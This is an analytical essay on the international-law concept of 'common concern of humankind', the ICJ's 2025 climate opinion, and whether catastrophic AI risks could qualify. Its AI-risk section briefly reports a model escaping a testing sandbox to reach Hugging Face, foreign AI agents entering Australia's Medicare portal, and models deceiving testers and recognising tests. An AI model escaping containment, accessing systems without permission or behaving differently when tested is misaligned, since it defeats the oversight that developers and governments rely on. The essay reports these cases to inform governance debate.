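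Lothian counts four treaties that refer to the concept: on climate, biodiversity, crops and intangible heritage. Only the first two include the words "of humankind". The African nature conservation convention, revised in 2003, probably belongs with those two, because its preamble calls the conservation of the global environment a common concern of humankind. The preamble also reaffirms each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources, as the biodiversity convention does.

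### Proposals beyond the environment

Scholars have tried to extend the principle much further. *The Prospects of Common Concern of Humankind in International Law*, Cottier and Ahmad's 2021 collection, includes studies of marine plastic, inequality within states, human rights, migration, and monetary and financial stability. Edith Brown Weiss, an American lawyer, has proposed treating fresh water as a common concern.

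The proposals rest on an analogy with climate change. Ahmad and Bogdanova give the example of grave and systematic human rights violations, which can drive people to flee. Large flows of refugees can endanger peace in the region, and Cottier requires a common concern to involve a threat to peace. The weakness of this argument is that it depends on harm to other countries. If a government tortures its prisoners but keeps its borders closed, there might be no refugees, and the argument would then do little for the victims. Inequality within a state is even harder to treat as a common concern, because most of the harm stays inside that state.

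No treaty appears to have adopted any of these proposals under the name of common concern. Ahmad and Bogdanova accept that none has done so for human rights, although governments came close in the Vienna Declaration of 1993. They called the protection of human rights a "legitimate concern of the international community", which answers the complaint that outsiders are meddling in a state's domestic affairs. Members of the International Monetary Fund already have a treaty duty to collaborate on stable exchange rates. Governments opened negotiations for a treaty on plastic in 2022, but their talks in Geneva in August 2025 ended without one.

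The members of the World Health Organization did not call pandemics a common concern of humankind in the Pandemic Agreement they adopted in May 2025. Pandemics had looked like a better candidate, since Covid-19 had killed millions of people and no country could keep it out for good. In the preamble, the members called the international spread of disease a global threat that needs the widest possible cooperation. But even straight after a disaster on this scale, they took care to protect their control over domestic policy by listing the sovereign right of states to make their own health laws among the agreement's principles, and by adding that nothing in it lets the organization order lockdowns or vaccinations.

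States have accepted common concern when it left their sovereignty intact and added no duty of its own. The version proposed by Cottier's group does add duties, so a government that accepted it for inequality or human rights would be agreeing to much more than governments did in 1992. That is probably one reason states have not adopted these extensions, though some of these fields also already had rules and institutions and little need for a new principle.

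The high seas negotiations suggest that negotiators must also have a use for the "common concern" label, since it failed there even though it threatened no state's territory. In the climate and biodiversity negotiations, the label let states acknowledge a shared problem while rejecting common heritage.

Common concern could serve the same purpose for AI. Developing countries may well ask for a share in the technology and its profits, and the United States and China, where the leading companies are, could answer that the common concern is the danger, not the technology. If they followed the biodiversity convention, they would add a paragraph reaffirming each state's sovereign rights over its own AI industry. Developing countries would then have reason to ask for separate articles on money, technology and the sharing of benefits, like those they obtained in 1992.

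## Have the courts made it binding law?

The governments that put common concern into treaties took care that it added no duty of its own. But judges can read more into a phrase than its drafters intended, and three international courts used this one in rulings on climate change in 2024 and 2025. Some lawyers believe the latest ruling, an opinion of the International Court of Justice, made common concern a legal principle.

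If states must cooperate on climate change because it is a common concern, a government could try to show that catastrophic AI risk is one too, and claim that the same duty applies. If the duty to cooperate on climate change comes from somewhere else, showing that AI risk is a common concern would prove much less.

### The rulings of 2024

In *The Common Concern of Humanity*, Omar Grech, who teaches international law at the University of Malta, sorts court rulings by how they use the concept. Some judges reason in line with it but never name it. Others name it but draw no legal consequence from it, which Grech calls rhetorical engagement. He calls a ruling "doctrinal" only when the concept is part of the reasoning behind the result.

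He puts the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in the rhetorical group. A commission of small island states had asked the tribunal what the Convention on the Law of the Sea requires of its parties on climate change. In its opinion of 21 May 2024, the tribunal recalled that climate change is a common concern of mankind, but it based the parties' duties on the convention, which already obliges them to protect the marine environment and prevent its pollution. The tribunal did not need the phrase once it had decided that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the sea.

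Grech gives more weight to *KlimaSeniorinnen*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided on 9 April 2024. An association of older Swiss women had complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change and that heatwaves endangered its members' health. The court rejected the complaints of four women who had also applied individually, because it did not think climate change affected them severely enough. But it let the association sue and found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. One reason it gave for letting associations sue was that climate change is a common concern of humankind, which calls for sharing burdens fairly between generations.

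According to Grech, the European court used the concept both to widen the right to sue and to interpret Switzerland's obligations. His claim about the right to sue is well supported. The obligations, however, came from the European Convention on Human Rights, and the women were suing their own government. The judgment binds Switzerland, but it did not settle the question that matters for collective action, which is what Switzerland owes to other states on the ground that climate change concerns them all.

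Grech also finds the logic of common concern in rulings that never mention it. He cites *Urgenda*, in which the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions further, and the German Constitutional Court's 2021 decision in *Neubauer*. He regrets that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights avoided the term in its recent opinion on climate change. But these rulings are weak evidence for the principle, because the judges were able to find demanding duties on climate change without relying on it.

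### How the International Court of Justice reasoned

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what obligations states have to protect the climate and what legal consequences they face for breaking them. The court replied on 23 July 2025 (*Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), it was the court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion.

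Uhm (2025), in *The ICJ Gives ‘Common Concern’ Principle Legal Teeth*, counts 11 mentions of common concern in the opinion. These are the main ones:

| Paragraph | What the court did with the phrase |
|---|---|
| 58 | Recounted the General Assembly's resolution of 1988 |
| 95 | Quoted the Assembly's description when it explained why it read the question broadly |
| 115 | Gave climate change as an example of the "problems of common concern" on which UN members must follow the principles of the UN Charter |
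| 126 | Described damage to the atmosphere, which the ozone treaties regulate, as an issue of common concern |
| 155 | Quoted the preamble of the Paris Agreement in a passage on fairness between generations |
| 285 | Gave common concern as one reason why states need to share technical knowledge |
| 308 | Called climate change a common concern at the end of its discussion of the duty to cooperate |
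| 325 | Quoted the preamble of the biodiversity convention |
| 440 | Quoted the preambles of the climate convention and the Paris Agreement before finding that parties owe their duties to all other parties |

The court first decided which law applied. Some governments had argued that only the climate treaties applied, because states had negotiated them as a careful compromise. The court disagreed because it found no sign that the parties had meant to exclude other rules (paragraphs 162 to 171). It could therefore look for duties in customary law, which also binds states outside the treaties.

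The court then considered which broader principles should guide its reading of the rules. Participants had proposed six: sustainable development, common but differentiated responsibilities (the idea that rich countries and large emitters should do more), equity, equity between generations, precaution, and the polluter-pays principle. The court accepted all but the last, which it rejected because the climate treaties do not contain it and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them (paragraph 160).

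Common concern was not among the six (paragraph 146), and the court did not add it to its final list (paragraphs 161 and 172). The court said the list is not exhaustive, so the omission does not amount to a rejection. But inclusion would not have made common concern a source of duties, because the court wrote that the guiding principles in the climate treaties "do not constitute standalone obligations" and that they help to interpret obligations found elsewhere (paragraph 178).

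The main obligation the court identified was the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment (paragraphs 132 to 139 and 272 to 300). It drew this duty from its earlier decisions. In *Corfu Channel* in 1949, it held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it applied the duty to areas beyond any state's control as well as to other states' territory. In *Pulp Mills*, a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay, it required a state to use all the means at its disposal to prevent such harm.

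Some governments objected that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, whereas climate change is a cumulative process to which every country contributes. The court answered that its 1996 wording already covered global environmental problems (paragraph 134). It added that states must take more care the more likely and serious the harm is (paragraph 275), and that the standard for the climate is "stringent" (paragraph 138).

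The court established the duty to cooperate separately, in paragraphs 140 to 142, without mentioning common concern there. It pointed to the UN Charter, which makes cooperation on international problems one of the UN's purposes, and to the General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, which spells out a duty to cooperate. The court had already treated that declaration, in 1986, as evidence of what states accept as law. It also pointed to states' practice and to the Stockholm Declaration, the Rio Declaration and many treaties, which repeat the duty for the environment. It added that preventing harm requires cooperation because states acting without coordination may achieve very little.

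In paragraphs 301 to 308, the court explained what the duty to cooperate requires in the case of climate change. States need not conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to agree on some form of collective action (paragraph 304). They must also work together on concrete emission targets, or on a method for deciding each state's contribution (paragraph 305). They may choose how to regulate their emissions, but they may not treat their efforts as purely voluntary and exempt from scrutiny (paragraph 306). The duties to cooperate and to prevent harm are also the standard for judging whether existing treaties still serve their purpose or whether states must do more (paragraph 307).

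The court wrote "Climate change is a common concern" only after that, in paragraph 308. In the next sentence it called cooperation "a pressing need and a legal obligation".

Much later in its opinion, the court considered to whom states owe these duties (paragraphs 439 to 442). On customary law, it reasoned that all states have a "common interest" in protecting commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. States therefore owe the international community as a whole (erga omnes) their customary duties to protect the climate, in particular the duty to prevent significant harm across borders.

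The court reasoned differently about the treaties. It recalled that states had acknowledged in the climate convention and the Paris Agreement that climate change is a common concern of humankind, which requires a global response. It concluded that these treaties protect an essential interest of all states, and that each party therefore owes its obligations under them to all the others (obligations erga omnes partes). A party that has suffered no special injury may still invoke another's failure to meet its main obligations on cutting emissions (paragraph 441).

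### Does the phrase produce the duty?

Three of the court's conclusions would stand even without the phrase "common concern". The court derived the duty to prevent harm from its own case law. It had declared the duty to cooperate part of customary law 166 paragraphs before it wrote that climate change is a common concern. It based its finding about customary duties erga omnes on the states' common interest in the atmosphere and the high seas.

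The court's finding on the treaties is the hardest to explain without the phrase "common concern of humankind". The court used the acknowledgement of a common concern as evidence that the parties had agreed to protect something in which they all had an interest. But it did not need that evidence, because it had already found obligations erga omnes partes in the conventions on genocide and torture, neither of which mentions a common concern of humankind. Paragraph 441 also suggests that the phrase was not essential. There the court gave all parties a legal interest in the main emission duties of "the climate change treaties", which it had defined to include the Kyoto Protocol, and states left the phrase out of that protocol. A defined term is weak evidence, but the court apparently saw no difference between treaties with the phrase and those without it.

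Two less prominent passages suggest that the phrase has some legal significance. In paragraph 285 the court wrote that states need to cooperate on technology and share what they know, and that this reflects both the complexity of the science and the status of climate change as an issue of common concern. The court used the phrase there to help describe what due diligence involves.

In paragraph 155 the court quoted the sentence of the Paris Agreement's preamble that links common concern to states' obligations on human rights and equity between generations. That sentence opens with "Acknowledging that", but the court introduced its quotation with "because", so it read common concern as a reason for states to consider those obligations when they act on the climate. But it treated equity between generations only as a guide to interpreting other rules (paragraph 157).

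Uhm, who teaches international law at Ajou University in South Korea, reads the opinion much more boldly. She argues that the court affirmed common concern as a legal principle with concrete implications, and in paragraph 308 tied it directly to the customary duty to cooperate. The two sentences are adjacent, so a reader could easily infer that the duty follows from common concern, but the court did not say so, and it had already given its reasons for the duty. In none of the passages in the table did it call common concern a principle. It wrote of "problems" and "issues" of common concern, which is close to ordinary English. It even applied the phrase to the subject of the ozone treaties, in which states had not used it.

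Uhm also relies on paragraph 95, which she reads as linking common concern to states' duty to control private companies. Such a link would matter for AI, since private companies develop most advanced systems. In that paragraph, however, the court was deciding how broadly to read the General Assembly's question. It chose a reading that covers companies within a state's jurisdiction, and remarked that this broad scope suited a problem the Assembly had called a common concern. The court derived the duty to regulate companies from due diligence instead, which requires a state to regulate both public and private operators and to enforce its rules (paragraphs 282 and 428).

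Grech calls the opinion a doctrinal breakthrough and describes common concern as a "bridge norm" that connects climate treaties, human rights and general international law. His best evidence is the court's finding on obligations erga omnes partes, which he reads reasonably. But his claim that the court based the principle of cooperation on common concern goes further than the text, given the sources the court cited in paragraphs 140 to 142.

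He might answer that "common interest" and "common concern" mean the same thing, so the court's choice between them hardly matters. This answer has some support, because in *Barcelona Traction*, which the court quoted in paragraph 441, it had described obligations erga omnes as "the concern of all States". But the court was describing duties that already existed, and it does not follow that whatever concerns everyone creates a duty.

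Grech's conclusions are also more cautious than his talk of a breakthrough suggests. He accepts that the court stopped short of declaring common concern a rule of custom, and he concludes that it is "closer than ever to becoming a general principle". Judge Manfred Lachs told a meeting of lawyers in Malta in 1990 that the concept had not yet become law, and on Grech's account that may still be true.

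The narrower reading, that the court used common concern to describe a problem other rules already governed and occasionally to help interpret those rules, fits the text better. The court's formal answers at the end of the opinion support this reading. They set out duties under the treaties, the customary duties to prevent harm and to cooperate, and duties under the law of the sea and human rights law, without mentioning common concern. The judges adopted these answers unanimously, but their vote did not commit each of them to every step of the reasoning, and several attached separate opinions or declarations.

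On this reading, the court's opinion is also compatible with the International Law Commission's 2021 statement that the phrase creates no rights and obligations "as such". The court could use the two climate preambles as an interpretive aid in deciding to whom the parties owe their existing obligations. It went further than the Commission in finding that states have customary duties erga omnes to protect the climate, but it based that finding on the states' common interest, not on the phrase.

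### Is it custom or a general principle?

Common concern could be law even if no court has ruled on it, because a rule can exist before a judge declares it. Showing that it is customary law would require evidence of both a general practice and the acceptance of that practice as law.

Nearly every state has accepted the phrase "common concern of humankind" in the climate and biodiversity treaties, but repeating it does not yet amount to the state practice that customary law requires, because a customary rule has to tell states to do something or refrain from something. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the International Court of Justice held that a treaty provision can become custom only if it is of a "fundamentally norm-creating character". A statement in a preamble that a problem concerns everyone does not have that character.

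States cooperate on the climate under particular articles of the climate treaties, and their conduct is evidence that they take those articles seriously. It would support a customary rule of common concern only if states acted the same way where no treaty required it, and said they did so because the matter was a common concern. The records of the Commission and of the negotiations on the high seas contain little evidence of this.

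The evidence that states accept common concern as law is weaker still. The governments that asked the Commission to restore the phrase named no duty that followed from it. The General Assembly's 1988 resolution also adds little. It recognised a fact about climate change and urged governments and organisations to act on it, whereas the 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, which the court accepted as evidence of custom, declared that states have a duty to cooperate with one another. The court also said that decisions by the parties to the climate treaties can be evidence of custom if they reflect practice and express a view of the law (paragraph 288). Supporters of common concern would need decisions in which states present it as a source of obligation.

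General principles of law are the more promising category, and the test for them is recognition by the community of nations. Common concern is about relations between states and has no obvious counterpart in national law, so its supporters would have to show that it formed within the international legal system. Under the International Law Commission's 2023 draft on general principles, a principle can form this way only if states recognise it as "intrinsic to the international legal system".

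The argument in favour is that states have openly recognised common concern for more than thirty years, in treaties with almost universal membership. The court let the principle of sustainable development guide the interpretation of treaties and the identification of customary rules because of its "continuous and uncontested universal recognition" (paragraph 147). One could say nearly the same of the statement that climate change is a common concern. A future court could therefore add common concern to the guiding principles without departing much from the 2025 opinion.

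States have recognised climate change and the loss of biodiversity as common concerns. They have not recognised a general principle under which any sufficiently grave problem becomes one, with automatic legal effects. They negotiated the recognition of each problem by name, and for others, such as pandemics, they chose a different phrase or none. This is a serious obstacle for AI, because an argument from general principles would have to cover a danger that no treaty has yet described as a common concern.

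The evidence so far supports a limited legal role for common concern. Where states have put it into a treaty, a court may use it to interpret the treaty's obligations, including who may complain about a breach. Common concern does not meet the test for customary law. The case for treating it as a general principle that guides interpretation is arguable for climate change and biodiversity, but much weaker for problems that states have not named as common concerns. Even if a court accepted such a principle, the guiding principles in the 2025 opinion suggest that it would help to interpret duties rather than create them.

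### How governments have responded

Advisory opinions do not bind states. A judgment of the International Court of Justice in a dispute between two countries binds both of them, but an advisory opinion is legal advice to the UN body that asked for it. Governments and courts still usually give these opinions great weight, because they show how the court interprets existing law, and the court would probably apply the same interpretation in a later dispute.

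Governments have so far given the 2025 opinion broad but not universal support. On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution in response by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to UN News' *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026). Vanuatu, the Pacific island state that had led the campaign for the opinion, introduced the text. The Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) lists the other members of its core group, including Barbados, Kenya, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Singapore.

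The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* (2026) lists the eight opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The United States had also worked against the resolution through diplomatic channels before the vote, according to Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026). The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026) reports that the resolution's sponsors toned down the text under pressure from major emitters.

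Requesting the opinion had caused much less open disagreement. In 2023, 132 states co-sponsored the request, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. Three years later, after the court had answered, 36 states opposed the follow-up or abstained. Endorsing an answer may be much riskier for a government than asking the question, because other states could use the answer against it.

Lawyers may treat the resolution as evidence of what states accept as law. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) describes it as states affirming what they believe international law requires of them. In the resolution, the Assembly welcomed the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" (quoted in IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*).

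That is useful support for the duties the court identified, above all the duties to prevent harm and to cooperate, but much weaker support for common concern as a separate principle. A government could vote to welcome the court's account of existing law without accepting that common concern creates duties, because the court had not said that it does.

The eight states did not free themselves from customary law by voting against. In the court's view, both duties already existed, so an objection in 2026 came too late. Leaving the climate treaties would not free a state either. The court wrote that customary obligations are the same for all states, and that a state outside the treaties has the full burden of showing that it meets those obligations if it does not cooperate in an equivalent way (paragraph 315). The United States will be in that position if it completes its withdrawal from the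 framework convention.

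## Do catastrophic AI risks qualify as a common concern?

No treaty defines "common concern of humankind", so anyone who wants to apply the label to catastrophic AI risks has to use tests that scholars have proposed.

### The proposed tests

Early writers described common concerns as truly fundamental or as reflecting universal values. Ahmad and Bogdanova object that these descriptions are too vague to exclude anything. They credit Cottier and his colleagues with the first consistent test, which has two parts.

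The first part requires a real cross-border problem that two or more states can solve or prevent only by acting together. This is easy to meet, since pollution in a river shared by two countries would qualify. The second part is much harder to meet, because the problem must also be likely to harm peace, stability and welfare across the world. Cottier chose these three because he regards protecting them as the core function of international law.

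The word "likely" is hard to apply to AI. A government could read it as requiring harm to be more probable than not, which nobody has shown for an AI catastrophe. It could also consider probability and severity together, as governments do when they regulate nuclear power stations. The second reading makes more sense because Cottier counts financial instability as a common concern, and it would be odd to include a probable banking crisis but exclude a small chance of mass death.

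In an earlier paper, *The Emerging Principle of Common Concern* (2012), Cottier wrote that nobody can draw up a final list of common concerns, partly because technological advances may create new ones. In his account, one government claims that a problem is a common concern, and others accept or reject the claim through what they say and do. A problem that passes both parts of the test is therefore only a candidate until states accept it.

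Murase argued by analogy when he proposed in the International Law Commission that degradation of the atmosphere be called a common concern of humankind. He reasoned that it resembled problems states had already recognised as common concerns. Ahmad and Bogdanova report that he thought analogy justified where state practice had not yet developed the law far enough, provided that the result agreed with emerging principles and customary rules. This is a method for proposing new law, and the Commission accepted his result only in a preamble.

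Sánchez Castillo (2020), Murase's former research assistant, made the case for the atmosphere in more detail in *International law and the sustainable governance of shared natural resources*. She argued that air pollution is already part of a recognised concern because black carbon, a component of soot, both pollutes the air and warms the climate. She also argued that a degraded atmosphere resembles the recognised concerns, since it affects human health and the environment and needs action by all states.

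The argument from connection gives little support for treating catastrophic AI risks as a common concern. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in July 2026 that data centres could use more electricity by 2030 than all but five countries, according to the United Nations. The resulting emissions fall under the common concern of climate change, but that connection has nothing to do with the risk of AI causing mass death. AI that helped someone build a pathogen would be more closely connected with epidemics, but states have not recognised epidemics as a common concern.

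The argument from likeness to recognised common concerns is more promising. Sánchez Castillo surveyed ten documents that contain the term, five of them treaties, and found two kinds of reason for using it. Climate change and the loss of biodiversity threaten life on Earth, while crop varieties and cultural heritage are essential to humanity in other ways. The first reason would also apply to an AI catastrophe. But all ten documents are about the environment, development or culture, and none is about a dangerous technology. The recognised cases also vary so widely, from climate change to traditional crafts, that likeness to them is weak evidence that AI risks qualify.

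### Does the danger cross borders?

AI meets Cottier's first condition fairly easily. Someone could use a system trained in one country to build a pathogen in a second, and the disease could reach a third within days. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone abroad with enough computing power can run a copy. *Committing to the responsible use of artificial intelligence in the international sphere*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), lists the design of bioweapons among the possible misuses of AI and calls collective action on the risks necessary.

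In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), 15 US state attorneys general then demanded that evidence be preserved. The case shows that a model can escape its developer's control, but it is weak evidence of danger to other countries because both companies are based in the United States.

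The Australian case is clearer. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) run by a company in another country entered the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia can make its portal more secure, but it has little say over how a foreign company trains and supervises its agents.

The two incidents are evidence that an AI system can act in countries where its developer has no business and no permission to act. Neither was close to a catastrophe. Human hackers often break into foreign websites, and breaking into a portal or a company's servers is far less serious than killing large numbers of people. The incidents also don't show whether an agent could sustain an attack while people tried to stop it.

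Cottier's first condition also requires a problem that states can solve only together. A government can license developers on its own territory, but that does not protect it from systems trained elsewhere, so some cooperation is necessary. It is less clear how many states have to take part. The Next Web reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, addressed his call for red lines to the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected some AI governance institutions to have universal membership and others to be small groups of like-minded nations.

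Cottier's test requires only two states, so AI would pass even if the United States, China and a few chip-making countries could deal with the danger by themselves. The International Law Commission's description is stricter because it refers to a problem that needs cooperation "from the entire international community". If a dozen governments could remove the danger, the rest would have an enormous interest in the result but little to contribute, which makes it difficult at present to claim that AI risks meet this description. The difficulty should shrink if the computing power needed for a dangerous system becomes cheaper, since more countries could then host one.

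### Is it likely to threaten peace, stability and welfare?

The evidence on Cottier's second condition is serious but incomplete. The broadest scientific review is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. More than 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel, according to a summary by the British research institute BISI, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). BISI highlights the finding that the gap between AI capabilities and safeguards is widening. This suggests that the risk is growing, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

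In July, the UN's own panel of 40 experts published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). The panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace (UN News, 2026). The United Nations quotes its co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. He also pointed to tests in which advanced models deceived people and could tell that they were being tested. This matters because governments would rely on such tests to find out how dangerous a system is.

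Bengio's sentence about guarantees does not establish how likely a catastrophe is. Scientists might be unable to rule one out because it is quite probable, or because it is very improbable but nobody can prove that it won't happen. According to a Reuters report in Business Standard (2026), the panel acknowledged a related dilemma, which is that policymakers need robust evidence to regulate AI well, but the evidence is lagging behind the technology.

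Experts also disagree widely about some of the dangers. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, found that some experts considered a loss of human control implausible, others considered it likely, and a third group thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

The case is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI released models under stricter safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons. Covid-19 has shown what a pandemic does to welfare and stability, so the severity of the harm is not in dispute. A government that wanted other states to accept AI risk as a common concern might therefore do better to begin with AI-assisted pathogens. Opponents could reply, however, that the common concern is then biological weapons, and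 that AI is only one of several ways to make them.

Nobody has shown that catastrophic AI risks meet the second condition if "likely" means more probable than not. They probably do meet it if more severe harms can count as likely at a lower probability. The International Court of Justice reasoned in a similar way when it required states to take more care the more likely and serious the harm is.

### How far does the comparison with climate change hold?

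Murase's method requires a recognised case that AI resembles, and climate change is the obvious one. But AI differs from climate change in several important ways.

Every country shares the climate and nobody made it, whereas a few firms in a few states make the most advanced AI. This difference matters less than it would if states had reserved the term "common concern" for shared natural systems. In the biodiversity convention, they also applied it to the conservation of biodiversity, even though conservationists count 17 countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, that together hold most of the world's known species. Much of that wildlife lives on private land, and all of it outside the sea lives on national territory.

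The biodiversity precedent is an imperfect match. In 1992 other states wanted Brazil to preserve something valuable it already had, whereas with AI they would want the United States and China to hold back something those countries are building. In this respect AI is closer to climate change. Coal-fired power stations are also valuable property on national territory, and other states want their owners to run them less because the harm crosses borders.

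Disagreement among experts is a better objection. Nearly all climate scientists now accept that humans are warming the planet, while AI researchers have no such consensus about catastrophic risks. But the General Assembly called climate change a common concern in 1988, before scientists had reached that consensus and two years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In that report, scientists still did not expect to detect the stronger greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations for at least a decade.

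The comparison with 1988 is limited, however. Climate scientists were already certain of the basic mechanism by which more greenhouse gas makes the surface warmer. AI researchers have no equally settled account of how a system would escape human control and then kill people on a large scale. They better understand how a system could help someone make a pathogen, which is another reason the claim about pathogens is easier to defend.

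States can call a danger a common concern without condemning the activity that causes it. They did so with climate change, even though fossil fuels powered the growth of every industrialised country, and the sustainable use of nature is one of the biodiversity convention's three objectives. AI also has large benefits. Guterres told the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that it "could compress decades of development into years", according to the United Nations. These benefits do not make the danger any less of a common concern, but they do make governments less willing to accept strict duties.

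Military use is a harder objection to answer. Guterres warned in the same speech that chips designed for civilian purposes were moving to the battlefield, and a government that expects AI to decide its next war will not want other states to have a say in how it develops the technology. The General Assembly's main resolutions on AI cover only the non-military domain. If states limited a common concern in the same way, it would exclude AI in nuclear warning systems, which governments themselves list among the dangers.

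Finally, climate change builds up over decades through the emissions of every country, while an AI catastrophe might happen within days and start with a single system. A precedent for such sudden dangers is *Epidemics, Pandemics and International Law* (2021), a resolution by the Institute of International Law, a private body of lawyers. It affirms that protecting people from epidemics is a common concern of humankind, and defines an epidemic as an infectious disease that is likely to spread rapidly to many people "in one country or in different countries". The label therefore covers a sudden danger that may begin, and even remain, inside one state. The biodiversity convention doesn't offer a similar precedent, because species mostly disappear gradually.

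The Institute's label also applies "regardless of the sources and cause of the disease", so it would cover an epidemic started with an AI-designed pathogen. Although the Institute was not writing about AI, its view implies that part of the catastrophic risk from AI already falls under a common concern.

The resolution does not show that states agree. Members of the World Health Organization left the phrase out of their Pandemic Agreement four years later. The resolution is also not independent support for Murase's method, because he was the Institute's rapporteur on epidemics too. Claudio Grossman, who had backed him on the atmosphere in the International Law Commission, was on the committee as well (Murase 2021, in *Epidemics and International Law*).

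Suddenness also creates a practical problem. Scientists can measure the temperature every year, and governments can change their targets in response. They have no such record for AI, only laboratory tests and incidents like those of 2026. According to The Next Web, these incidents have changed the debate, because the case for red lines "now rests partly on incident reports" where it used to rest on extrapolation. Governments can learn from an incident report that control failed on one occasion, but not how close the failure came to disaster.

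None of these differences disqualifies catastrophic AI risks as a common concern. The answers on territory, benefits and suddenness are good enough for an argument by analogy, but those on expert disagreement and military use are weaker.

### Have states said so?

No state appears to have called AI or its dangers a common concern of humankind in a treaty, a UN resolution or a summit declaration. Scholars of the principle have written almost nothing on the subject either. In the collection by Cottier and Ahmad, the closest passage is one sentence by Cottier on cyberspace, information technology and big data.

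States came closest to recognizing catastrophic AI risks as a common concern in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, adopted. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". They also agreed to work on identifying "AI safety risks of shared concern".

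These three phrases cover most of what Cottier's test requires, and "shared concern" is almost the same term as "common concern". But the signatories used it for risks they had yet to identify. They said international cooperation was the best way to address AI risks, which is weaker than saying states must cooperate. They also made up less than a sixth of the UN's members.

All 193 UN members have said less about catastrophe in the texts on AI they have adopted together. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, which the United States had proposed, without a vote. The resolution is mainly about using AI for development, and it lists accidents and malicious actors last among the risks, after digital divides, discrimination and false information. Resolution 78/311, which China proposed and the Assembly adopted that July, is about helping developing countries build their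 own AI capacity.

In September 2024 the members added a Global Digital Compact. The Irish Times' *A global pact to keep AI in check* (2024) quotes its aim to improve the international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity" and its reference to an urgent need to assess and address "the potential impact, opportunities and risks of AI systems". The compact deals mainly with the effects of these risks on sustainable development and individual rights. In resolution 79/325, of August 2025, the Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It asked the panel to assess opportunities, risks and impacts, but did not call any of the risks a concern of humankind.

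The wording probably became milder because the larger group had different priorities. Many developing countries have more reason to fear missing out on AI than losing control of systems they do not have. Guterres has taken up their demand for influence, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports.

In December 2024, the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI and its implications for international peace and security. The title connects AI with peace, which helps anyone applying Cottier's test. But the members were thinking mainly of armed forces and their weapons, not of a civilian system that gets out of control.

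UN officials have used stronger language than governments. In September 2026, Türk warned the Human Rights Council of an existential risk. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue and of the scientific panel told UN News (2026) that guardrails everyone accepts are needed. CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence* includes an earlier appeal to the Security Council for "common measures" on the transparency, accountability and oversight of AI. At the Geneva meeting, Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, also called for collective action, but her examples were sexual deepfakes, a different kind of serious harm.

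These statements are evidence of what officials fear, and they may influence governments. But officials do not speak for states in lawmaking. The Next Web points out that the Human Rights Council cannot bind states and that there is no agreement on red lines.

China and the United States have taken different positions on global AI governance. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called AI governance "a common task faced by all countries in the world", which is close to common concern in substance. The United States told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In Cottier's account, a problem becomes a common concern partly through governments claiming that it is one. No government has yet done so for AI, and the United States, which has the leading companies, might well reject the claim.

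Some calls for international action on AI use the phrase "global public good", which is poor evidence that anyone accepts catastrophic AI risks as a common concern. They also apply the phrase to two different things. The scientists' statement published in Noema uses it for AI safety. In a separate declaration, described in GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*, Bengio and other researchers and company officials applied it to AI itself. China has also called AI an international public good.

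People who call AI itself a public good usually mean that everyone should have access to it and share in its benefits. It is doubtful that AI is a public good in the economic sense, because a company can easily exclude customers who do not pay. As a legal idea, shared access and benefits is closer to common heritage than to common concern, and a government could support it while denying that AI poses any catastrophic danger.

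The General Assembly could call catastrophic AI risks a common concern of humankind without a treaty. It applied that label to climate change in a non-binding resolution in 1988, and it could have done the same for AI risks when it created the AI panel in 2025. Any government could propose the wording in the Assembly or raise the idea at the second Global Dialogue, which the UN has scheduled for May 2027 in New York.

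## If AI qualified, what would states have to do?

If the General Assembly adopted such wording and the leading AI powers accepted it, the example of climate change suggests that states would owe each other little that they did not owe already. Cottier wants recognition to create much stronger obligations. In *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind*, he attaches three duties to a common concern: states must consult and cooperate, deal with the problem within their own jurisdiction, and take measures against states that leave the work to others. He calls this a "future principle" and does not present the duties as existing law.

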